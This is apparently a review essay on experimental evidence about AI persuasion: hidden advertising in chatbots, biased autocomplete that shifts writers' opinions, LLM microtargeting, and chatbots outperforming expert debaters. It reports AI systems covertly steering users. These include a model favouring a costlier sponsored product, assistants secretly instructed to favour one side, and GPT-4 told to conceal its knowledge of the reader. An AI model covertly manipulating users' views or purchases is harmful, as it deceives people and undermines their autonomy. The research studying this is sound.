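In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 179 people to a chatbot with no advertisements, one with unlabelled advertisements in its answers, or one with labelled advertisements. Even in the labelled group, 49% of people noticed no advertising. People rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. Labelling the advertisements made the chatbot seem less trustworthy and more intrusive.

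These three groups provide a baseline and a comparison between covert and overt versions. But the chatbots with advertisements also built a profile of each user, so personalisation might explain why people liked their unlabelled answers better. The study was small, with about 60 people per group, and it measured what people thought of the chatbot, not what they would buy.

None of this shows how much hidden promotion costs shoppers. In the book experiment, the sponsored books were on average as good a match as the others, so people who followed the chatbot's advice probably lost little. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models recommend when the company's interests conflict with the user's. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. No shoppers took part in these tests. Measuring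 the cost would take an experiment that randomly varies the sponsored product's price and records how much more people pay when the chatbot promotes it.

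## A biased writing assistant against the same arguments as plain text

Autocomplete tools in email programs and word processors suggest how a sentence might continue, and the writer can accept the suggestion or ignore it. If the tool favours one side of an issue, people may make its arguments in their own writing. To find out whether writing with the tool makes the arguments more persuasive, researchers need a comparison group that reads the same arguments as plain text.

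An early experiment on biased writing assistants had no group that read the same arguments as plain text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest got suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers and 26% of those with the critical assistant.

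These shifts amount to 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. Merely using an assistant can't explain them, because the two assistants moved people in opposite directions. Demand effects are also unlikely to explain them, since only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. Even if all of those people had shifted by 0.21 standard deviations, the average effect in the meta-analysis of deliberate cues, the overall result would have changed by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

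But the suggestions also contained arguments, which might have persuaded people just as well as plain text. Jakesch and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that new information was the whole explanation: the assistant affected people's writing from the first sentence instead of gradually, and most people didn't notice its bias. Neither is very strong. Accepting a favourable opening sentence changes what someone has written, whether or not it convinced them. And people can learn a new argument without noticing that its source is one-sided.

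### A group that only read the arguments

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested the information explanation directly in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

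One group wrote unaided. A second group got autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, which was instructed to favour standardised tests. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a question about standardised testing, mixed with questions on unrelated topics to disguise the study's purpose.

According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people answered on a scale where 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes. The autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided group, which is equivalent to about 12 points on a 100-point scale. The list makes it possible to split this total effect in two:

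Total effect of autocomplete = (list − no assistance) + (autocomplete − list)

Comparing the plain-text list with no assistance measures the effect of reading the arguments, and comparing the writing assistant with the list measures what the tool adds. An experiment with only a no-assistance baseline measures the sum of the two effects. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that autocomplete had a stronger influence than the list, so the tool added to the effect of the arguments.

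Their abstract doesn't give the size of this difference, but it must be less than half a point if the list persuaded people at all. The sample size suggests a rough lower limit. If the three groups had 495 people each and the answers had a standard deviation of 1.2, which is realistic for a five-point scale, the difference would have to be at least about 0.15 points to be significant. On these assumptions, the tool contributed at least roughly a third of the total effect.

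### How closely the list matched the suggestions

All three groups wrote an essay, so writing about the topic cannot explain why autocomplete did better than the list. But the two groups that received the AI's arguments differed in several other ways.

The autocomplete and list groups probably spent different amounts of time reading. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. In an average session of about 250 seconds, suggestions were on screen for about 110. Most people would read a 200-word list in less than half that time. Autocomplete also produces a new suggestion at each pause, so it can repeat an argument several times in different words. And people may see the last suggestion just before they answer the attitude question, whereas the list group wrote a whole essay between reading the list and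 answering. More reading, repetition and recency could make any text more persuasive, even text that people couldn't insert into their essays.

The suggestions also continued the writer's own sentence, which a fixed list of arguments cannot do. In an example from Science News, someone typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. This difference is acceptable if the question is whether autocomplete as a whole is more persuasive than a leaflet, because adapting to the writer is part of what autocomplete does.

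The list may also have made the bias more obvious than the writing assistant did. Several arguments for the same side look one-sided when they appear together, while a single suggested phrase looks ordinary. If people resisted the list for that reason, the assistant was more persuasive partly because its bias was harder to notice. Researchers could help check this by asking the list group whether the arguments seemed balanced.

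The experiment therefore supports the claim that one-sided arguments shift attitudes more when autocomplete supplies them during writing than when people read them in a list beforehand. It doesn't show which feature of autocomplete is responsible. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the preprint, concluded that the influence is "not fully explained by the additional information" in the suggestions, which is about the strongest conclusion the design supports. The later abstract attributes part of the influence to people incorporating biased viewpoints into their own writing. That is plausible, but Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify a specific mechanism.

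Researchers could separate some of these features by recording the suggestions that each autocomplete user saw and showing them to two other people:

| Group | When people see the suggestions | Can they insert them with a key? |
|---|---|---|
| List | All at once, before writing | No |
| Side panel | One at a time, while writing | No |
| Autocomplete | One at a time, while writing | Yes |

All three groups would then see the same amount of text with the same repetition. Comparing the side panel with the list would show the effect of timing. Comparing autocomplete with the side panel would show the effect of suggestions that continue the writer's sentence and take one key press to accept.

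### Writers who accepted no suggestions

Folhapress' *Em teste, sugestões de IA em texto influenciam opinião de autores* (2026) reports that 30.8% of people offered autocomplete suggestions in the first experiment and 35.3% in the second declined them all. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that people who used none of the suggested text still ended up closer to the AI's position.

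These people chose to decline the suggestions, so the comparison with the whole unaided group isn't randomised. It probably understates how far the suggestions moved them. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing started out further from the AI's position than average.

People who accepted none of the AI's words could still have persuaded themselves through their own writing, possibly because the suggestions influenced what they typed. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, replaying each session to prompt their memories. Several said that suggestions appeared while they were still working out what to say. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one recalled. Writers then tended to consider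 whether they agreed with the suggestion, and often kept its idea while changing the wording or adding their own experience. They still felt in control because they could delete anything they didn't like.

The session logs are broadly consistent with these accounts. On average, people took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner than unaided writers, so evaluating suggestions seems to have used up much of the time they saved. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction, had 65% higher odds of writing about that topic in their own words.

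That last figure is a correlation, and the writing could have influenced the suggestions, because the assistant continues what someone has already begun. A person writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues describe their work as "not strictly causal", and they did not test whether the writers who borrowed the most ideas also changed their opinions the most. Some of the people they interviewed argued against suggestions they disliked, which might strengthen the writer's original view.

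Williams-Ceci mentioned three possible explanations to Dolan. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or have the AI's arguments fresh in mind. If the last explanation is right, the effect should fade as people forget the arguments. Both experiments measured only short-term effects, so asking for people's opinions again a few weeks later would help test this.

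### Can the warnings serve as an overt version?

We can learn little about concealment from the comparison with the list, because the researchers hadn't told either group that the arguments were deliberately one-sided. The second experiment comes closer to testing concealment because it included warnings. Its 1,097 participants gave their opinions weeks in advance and later wrote about one of four topics. This time, GPT-4 generated the suggestions, which opposed the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, and supported genetically modified crops and fracking. People who received them moved towards the AI's position, while the unaided group did not, which rules out a general drift in opinion as the cause.

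Few people noticed the bias. Science News reports that about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and Dolan adds that most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of people disagreed that the suggestions were balanced when the assistant shared their view, compared with 30% when it contradicted them.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift in attitudes. If we treat the warned group as using an overtly biased assistant and the unwarned group as using a covertly biased one, concealing the bias had almost no effect on the shift.

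Whether that reading is fair depends partly on what the warning said. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they warned people "to be careful, that the AI is going to be (or was) biased". The same article describes the warning as being about misinformation, while Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A notice about mistakes doesn't tell writers that the assistant is meant to persuade them. A warning about bias comes closer, but a fully overt version would say that someone had set up the assistant to favour a particular side. Without that information, writers who find each suggestion reasonable may conclude that the warning doesn't apply to what they're reading.

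Writers also had to take in the warning. If they did, they should have rated the suggestions as less balanced than unwarned writers did. Without that difference, the null result might only mean that people forgot or ignored the warning, so both groups effectively received the covert version.

The experiment's precision is also limited. Suppose the researchers had split the participants evenly into four groups (unaided, unwarned, warned and debriefed), with about 274 people in each. If the standard deviation is again 1.2 and the correlation between earlier and later opinions is 0.7, the experiment could reliably detect a reduction of about 0.2 points, or around 40% of a half-point shift. It would probably have detected a warning that halved the effect, but could easily have missed one that cut it by a quarter.

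The debriefing is easier to interpret than the advance warning in one respect, because the debriefed and unwarned groups had the same experience until they finished their essays. Any difference between them would therefore come from people correcting their opinions afterwards. An advance warning may also change how people read and write if they expect it to matter. In the experiment on flashed drink names, a warning after the event worked as well as one before it. Correction may be harder here because writers have already made the AI's arguments in their own essays, and they can discount the assistant without discounting what they wrote.

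Disclosing a chatbot's persuasive purpose roughly halved the change in people's opinions in the UK experiment, so the warnings could have failed either because the assistant was a writing tool or because they were vaguer than that disclosure. Researchers could test this by telling one group which side the assistant was instructed to favour and repeating it beside every suggestion. Williams-Ceci has also wondered whether interventions need to appear alongside the biased suggestions to work.

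## Personalised messages against generic and mismatched ones

An AI model with personal data about someone could tailor political messages to them, which is called *microtargeting*. In an example from the University of Oxford (2024), a liberal, non-religious 28-year-old woman with a college degree and a conservative, religious 61-year-old man who only finished high school get very different messages. Many people fear that AI will make microtargeting cheap enough to use on every voter, and that a message written for one person will be especially persuasive to them.

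### An older dispute about targeted advertising

Microtargeting became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election. Researchers still disagree about how well it works. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) calls its benefits "well-established", while *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed.

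Much of the dispute is about whether different messages move different people. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that microtargeting depends on this. Suppose message A moves extraverts by 6 points and introverts by 4, while message B moves extraverts by 4 and introverts by 6. If the two groups are equally large, giving everyone their matching message moves opinion by 6 points on average, compared with 5 for sending everyone message A. But if message C moves both groups by 7 points, sending it to everyone works better than matching A and B to personality.

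*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) concludes that microtargeted messages are rarely more persuasive than the single best message for the whole population. Other research has found that advertisements work better when they match how introverted or extraverted the reader is. The largest study from before AI-written messages, by Tappin and colleagues, found that targeting helped on some issues but not others.

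### Three comparison groups for a tailored message

In the invented example, the tailored messages have a total effect of 6 points whether or not message C exists. A no-message baseline therefore can't show whether tailoring helps. Three other comparison groups are more useful:

| Comparison group | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| The best generic message | The issue, the side it takes and its length | What tailoring adds to a message that could go to everyone |
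| A message tailored to someone else | The same, plus the instruction to tailor | How much it matters that the message fits the reader |
| The same AI and instructions, without personal data | Everything except the data and what the AI does with them | What the data add |

The second comparison can hold the wording constant. If researchers write one message for extraverts and one for introverts, and show both to both groups, the same words appear in the matched and mismatched conditions. A badly written message then weakens both conditions equally, much as swapping the labels on self-help tapes balanced the hidden content. The third comparison can't hold the wording constant, because a model given different information writes a different message.

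But the mismatched comparison exaggerates the benefit of tailoring. In the example without message C, matched messages beat mismatched ones by 2 points (6 − 4) but a generic message by only 1 (6 − 5). The gap has two parts:

Matched − mismatched = (matched − generic) + (generic − mismatched)

The difference in persuasion between a tailored message and a mismatched one combines the gain from tailoring with the harm from tailoring to the wrong person. An experiment without a generic message can't separate these effects, because a tailored message could beat a mismatched one even if it is no more persuasive than a generic one.

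### Four political issues and 8,587 readers

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, included both a generic and a mismatched condition. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, such as age, religion, occupation and party. About 10% then went straight to the opinion questions. The others first read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had written to support a position on one of four issues.

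GPT-4 tailored the message to between one and nine of the participant's own attributes for 64% of the sample, and to incorrect attributes for 10%. For another 16%, it wrote a generic message without any personal data. The table shows each condition's effect relative to the no-message group, in percentage points.

| Issue | Generic | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
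| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the matched messages did persuade people, but the generic ones did at least as well.

The NATO result shows that a mismatched control can mislead when it is the only control. Matched messages were nearly six times as persuasive as mismatched ones (5.62 points against 0.96), a significant gap of 4.66 points. But generic messages were more persuasive than either, at 8.37 points. Matched messages scored 2.75 points below them and mismatched messages 7.41 points below, so the gap came from the harm of tailoring to the wrong person, not from a benefit of tailoring. A campaign that relied only on the comparison with mismatched messages would have switched from generic messages to less persuasive ones.

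On average, matched messages did 1.37 points worse than generic ones, but the difference was not significant. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3.6 to +0.9 points, so a large average benefit from this kind of tailoring is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Matched messages also didn't significantly beat mismatched ones on average, so it isn't clear that the fit between message and reader mattered much.

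Hackenburg and Margetts's tailored and generic conditions differed in more than personal data. The tailored prompts also told GPT-4 that it was an expert in microtargeting and shouldn't reveal that it knew anything about the reader, while the generic prompt left this out. Hackenburg and Margetts called the generic condition the "best message", but GPT-4 wrote it without personal data, and they didn't choose it by testing several messages. If a campaign chose its generic message that way, it would be harder for tailored messages to beat.

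The tailoring may also have been too weak to matter. Readers of matched messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say the message would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to them. Giving GPT-4 more attributes didn't significantly help either.

### Tailoring with and without a conversation

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school teaching with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's starting position, or in either direction for most people who began in the middle. It used one of four methods: a generic message, a message tailored to the person's background, a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly, or a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves.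 Two active control groups read or chatted about board games.

Most of the methods moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points relative to the controls, although the motivational interview had no significant effect on views about immigration. The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation had similar effects, and the interview was often the weakest. Argyle and colleagues had expected the interview to do best and the generic message worst. They estimate that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit from tailoring.

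GPT-4 also had the person's background in both kinds of conversation, so a conversation differs from the generic message in both format and GPT-4's access to personal data. Comparing conversations with the tailored message better isolates the effect of conversation, because GPT-4 had the same personal data in both conditions.

The researchers had a model summarise each text's main argument in one sentence, and the summaries overlapped strongly across conditions. They took this as evidence that the test was fair, since no method had better arguments than another. But the overlap also suggests that tailoring mostly changed how GPT-4 presented an argument, not which argument it chose. If different arguments work best for a farmer and a nurse, the experiment may have left out much of what tailoring could do.

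### GPT-4 as a Democrat or a Republican

A persuader can also tailor a message by sounding like someone on the reader's own side. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged, writing as a partisan Democrat, as a partisan Republican or without a role. They instructed it to use a party's language and beliefs without naming the party. The 4,955 participants, about half from each party, were spread across nine conditions, including one with no message and two with messages by human consultants.

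GPT-4 wrote only three texts for each combination of role, issue and side. Republicans and Democrats read the same texts, so a "Republican" message was aligned for Republicans and misaligned for Democrats. This makes the comparison between aligned and misaligned messages unusually well controlled. The comparison with messages written without a role is less well controlled, because it depends on two different sets of three texts.

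| Advantage of aligned messages over | Arguing for a position | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned messages | +1.71 points | +0.58 points |
| Messages without a role | +1.23 points | −1.28 points |

None of these averages differs significantly from zero, but on individual issues the choice of comparison group mattered. Aligned messages against vaccine mandates beat misaligned ones by 3.69 points but did 0.33 points worse than messages without a role, so the apparent benefit came entirely from the misaligned messages doing badly. On the claim that elections are rigged, aligned messages beat misaligned ones by 4.26 points and messages without a role by 2.55 points. The 2.55-point gap could be a real gain from alignment, but it was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

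Participants were right only 46% of the time about which party GPT-4 was imitating. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may represent partisans' beliefs inaccurately or rely on stereotypes. The results therefore apply to imitations that many participants didn't recognise.

### Positive results for personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) drew a more positive conclusion from seven studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements written by GPT-3, such as one for somebody "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for somebody "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted people were, the more they preferred the extravert's advertisement. Across all seven studies, 20 of 33 such tests were statistically significant.

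Most of these tests compared matched messages with mismatched ones or with messages for other traits, so they can't show that a matched message beats a good generic one. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether matching helped or mismatching hurt. The apparent benefit also depends on the choice of mismatch. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) estimates from similar experiments that tailored messages would persuade 2,490 more people per 100,000 than a typical mismatch, and 11,405 more than the worst possible mismatch.

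The last study by Matz and colleagues did include generic advertisements. The 297 participants had taken a personality test months earlier, and ChatGPT tailored advertisements to each person's most extreme trait. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who first saw a generic one, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For Nike sneakers, the differences were 0.17 points and about $5, and neither was significant.

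The Rome result is the best evidence here that tailoring can beat a generic message, but the advertisements also differed in other ways. In the published examples, the generic one has about 70 words and three hashtags, while the three tailored ones have about 95 to 120 words and no hashtags. The tailored ones may have been better advertisements for any reader. Showing the extravert's version to introverts as well would have tested this.

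One of the earlier studies also tested the effect of disclosure. Its 471 participants were in three groups. One was told that an AI had written the advertisements, another was also told that the AI had tailored them to different personalities, and the third was told neither. The link between personality and preference didn't differ significantly between the groups, but with fewer than 160 people in each, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

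### A small benefit from personal data

The most precise estimate comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments on political chatbots with 76,977 participants in the UK. In some conditions, the researchers gave the chatbot people's starting opinions and their written reasons for them. In others, they trained models on such data and on demographic and political details. The chatbots had a persuasive effect of 8.5 points without personalisation, and personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

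This is a real gain of about 5%, and its small size helps explain the earlier null results. If the standard deviation is 25 and ratings before and after correlate at 0.8, a study needs about 19,500 people per group to detect a difference of 0.43 points, by Lehr's rule. Hackenburg and Margetts had fewer than 9,000 people in total, and their interval for the average benefit includes 0.43. The three studies of political opinion with smaller samples are therefore compatible with this estimate.

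### Why the results differ

The choice of comparison group explains part of the disagreement, since most of the positive results on personality come from comparisons with mismatched messages. It can't explain the result for the Rome advertisement, which beat a generic one by 0.31 standard deviations. The chatbots' effect of 0.43 points is less than 0.02 standard deviations on an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points. The Rome estimate is imprecise, but even the lower end of its interval, 0.08, is several times larger than the chatbots' effect.

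The studies also measured different outcomes. Matz and colleagues asked people whether an advertisement was persuasive and what they would pay, whereas the political experiments measured support for a policy. People can enjoy a message that suits them without changing their minds. A holiday can also offer different things to different people, while a policy on sanctions is the same for everyone. The tailored Rome advertisements offered extraverts nightlife and told disorganised people that they could sleep in. A generic advertisement might leave out these reasons to go.

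Researchers also meant different things by "personalised". In a letter responding to the 2024 political experiment, Teeny and Matz argued that GPT-4 hadn't personalised the messages enough and that simple demographic facts were a poor substitute for personality. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first point but not the second. They wrote that age, race and party strongly shape political views, and that real campaigns have these data but rarely have personality scores. That is a good reason to study demographic targeting, but it doesn't show that it works at least as well as targeting by personality. An experiment could test this by tailoring messages on the same policy to each kind of data and comparing both with a generic message.

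The chatbot experiments also used "personalised" narrowly, to mean that the chatbot was given personal data about the participant. A chatbot without such data still learns about people from what they type and can adapt its replies. The 0.43 points therefore measure what the data add to a conversation that is already partly tailored. To measure the effect of adapting at all, researchers could show some participants a transcript of the chatbot's conversation with somebody else, as the equivalent of a mismatched message.

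## Chatbots against no conversation, written messages and expert humans

The chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025 had an 8.5-point effect, and personal data added little to it. The control group had no persuasive conversation, so the effect includes both the arguments and anything a live conversation with an AI adds to them. Researchers can start to separate the two by giving some people the arguments in writing, or by having a skilled human hold the conversation.

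### A conversation against a 200-word message

In two of the three 2025 experiments, some participants read a 200-word message the model had written instead of talking to it. The table shows effects in points relative to the control group.

| Model | Message | Conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 | 9.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 3.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation had a 41% larger effect than a short message with GPT-4o and a 52% larger effect with GPT-4.5. The 41% doesn't quite match their other figures, since the exact difference of 2.94 points is 48% of 6.1. With either model, the short message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect.

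The remaining third may not come from the back-and-forth. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute, so the people who talked to the chatbot probably also saw many more arguments. To isolate the effect of the exchange itself, researchers would need a control group that read an equally long text, such as a transcript of someone else's conversation. The existing comparison is still useful to a campaign choosing between sending a short message and offering a chat.

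In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) concluded that conversation has no advantage over a written paragraph. Their 200 participants answered five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax fatty food. Half then discussed the questions with a partner on the messaging app Telegram, and half read paragraphs written by their partner. The partner was either a person or a GPT-4 bot, and participants knew which. Everyone then answered the questions again. People who talked to the bot changed 19.2% of their answers, and people who read its paragraphs changed 18.4%. With human partners, the figures were 23.6% and 21.2%.

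Each group had only 50 people. Even if their 250 answers were all independent, the 95% confidence interval for the bot's advantage in conversation would run from about −6 to +8 percentage points. A 41% advantage would be 7.5 points, so the study can't rule out what the larger experiments found. Havin and Kleinman also cite Bayes factors as evidence of similarity, but such tests usually compare "no difference" with differences much larger than the one in dispute.

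The study also had no group without a message, and it counted changes in either direction. People often answer a difficult yes-or-no question differently the second time. If 10% of answers would have changed anyway, the bot's paragraphs accounted for only about 8 percentage points, and a 41% advantage would be about 3 points, far too small for this study to detect. Partners did have some influence, because people changed their answers more often when their partner had disagreed with them. But the bot had little chance to overwhelm anyone with information, because a second model shortened each of its messages before it was sent.

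### Chatbots without instructions to persuade

A conversation can change someone's opinion even when the chatbot takes no side. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals with the model, which had no instructions to persuade them. The rest talked about travel.

This active control mattered because half of the topics were about chatbots themselves, such as how human-like they should be, and talking to any chatbot for ten minutes might change someone's views on those topics.

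Discussing the proposals shifted opinions significantly more than chatting about travel did. Hewitt and colleagues call the changes modest next to those in studies that instruct models to persuade, but the measures are hard to compare. On the political proposals, answers moved by an average of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 10. That figure ignores direction, so random inconsistency in people's answers adds to it. The 8.5 points in the 2025 experiments, by contrast, are a net movement towards the side the chatbot argued for.

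Average opinion on the proposals tended to move as it had in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. The travel group showed no such pattern. Some of a persuasive chatbot's total effect may therefore come from learning about an issue and thinking it through, which people would also do with a neutral chatbot. To measure what the instruction to persuade adds, researchers could have two groups discuss the same issue with the same model and tell the model to persuade only one of them.

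### Five kinds of human persuader

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues criticise an early way of assessing AI persuasion. OpenAI rated its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion in 2024, based mainly on how persuasive raters thought its messages were. Such judgments rarely correlate with how much a message changes people's opinions.

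Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured opinion change and gave humans and AI the same task. Online participants rated one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the partner was human. They instructed the AI models to persuade with facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in 2025. An active control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

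| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect relative to control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

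The experiment gave the humans a good chance. The tournament began with 1,154 people and kept roughly the best tenth. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the most persuasive could win £1,000. As part of their coaching, the debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in them.

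Coaching made the debaters' messages 19% longer but raised their persuasive effect by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). No individual persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average of 13.9 points in the first two studies. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

AI's headline 4.6-point lead over the debaters comes from a model that pools AI conversations from three studies run at different times. Compared only with AI conversations in their own study, the debaters were 6.0 points behind (4.6 to 7.4). The 6.0-point figure is the better randomised comparison, because the researchers assigned people to an AI or a debater within each study, not across studies.

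In a comparison of AI with human canvassers, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Relative to a non-political chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, but they normally work in person and may have been less effective in a chat window.

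### How long the effects lasted

The researchers invited everyone back in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the three opinion studies rated the issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which left AI 1.5 points ahead. In the donation study, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

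Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that effects lasting this long are hard to explain as participants trying to please the researchers. That is fair for the effect that remained at follow-up, but this was only about 14% of AI's original effect. The follow-up can't show whether the rest was real persuasion that faded or partly a demand effect.

### Holding the AI to human length and speed

The humans and the AI argued in the same format, but the AI's replies were longer and faster. In the first study, the human debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In the second study, the researchers therefore added a constrained AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for an average of 51 words.

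The models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day:

New target = (debaters' average − share collected × average so far) / (1 − share collected)

Suppose the goal is an average of 51 words, and the AI has averaged 60 after 40% of the planned conversations. The new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If the AI averages 45 words in the remaining conversations, its final average will be 51.

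| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Turns | Points behind unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | Under 1 | 6.5 | |

AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, falling from 4.1 points to 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6). As with the earlier comparisons, the lead is a sum:

AI − debaters = (AI − constrained AI) + (constrained AI − debaters)

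The first bracket marks a difference of 4.2 points in a nearly matched comparison. Both versions used the same persuasive strategy and talked for about the same number of turns, so the difference must come from the length and speed of the replies. The second bracket marks a difference of practically zero, with an interval narrow enough to pass an equivalence test with a limit of 2 points. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage over the debaters came from how much it could write and how fast.

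The constrained AI and the debaters were less closely matched. The AI's conversations had more turns, so it wrote about 350 words in total, compared with about 280 for a debater. But the debaters had coaching for this task, while the AI followed a strategy that researchers had selected in experiments without these limits. An AI with instructions designed for short messages might have done better.

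The unmatched comparison is still the right one for many purposes, such as deciding whether to replace human persuaders with AI, because a campaign has no reason to make its chatbot wait 92 seconds. But the experiment also slowed the humans down. To make sure none of them used AI, it didn't let them paste text or type while waiting for a reply. Campaign volunteers who can paste prepared answers might do better than the debaters did.

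### Whether more claims explain the advantage

The constraint changed length and speed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it made more factual claims. It made about 37 per conversation without the constraint and about 12 with it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. People also rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for enjoyment and for making them feel understood.

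The coached debaters don't fit this explanation very well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. The constrained AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Either each human claim was more persuasive, or the number of claims is partly a proxy for something else that affects persuasion. For instance, an AI that answers instantly and at length leaves people less time to think of objections.

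Speed may also have affected how human the AI seemed. Participants rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human-like, although the earlier experiments with human and AI labels suggest that seeming human has a small or uncertain effect on persuasion. To test directly whether making more claims makes the AI more persuasive, researchers could fix the length and speed of its replies and randomly assign it to make many claims or few.

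### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

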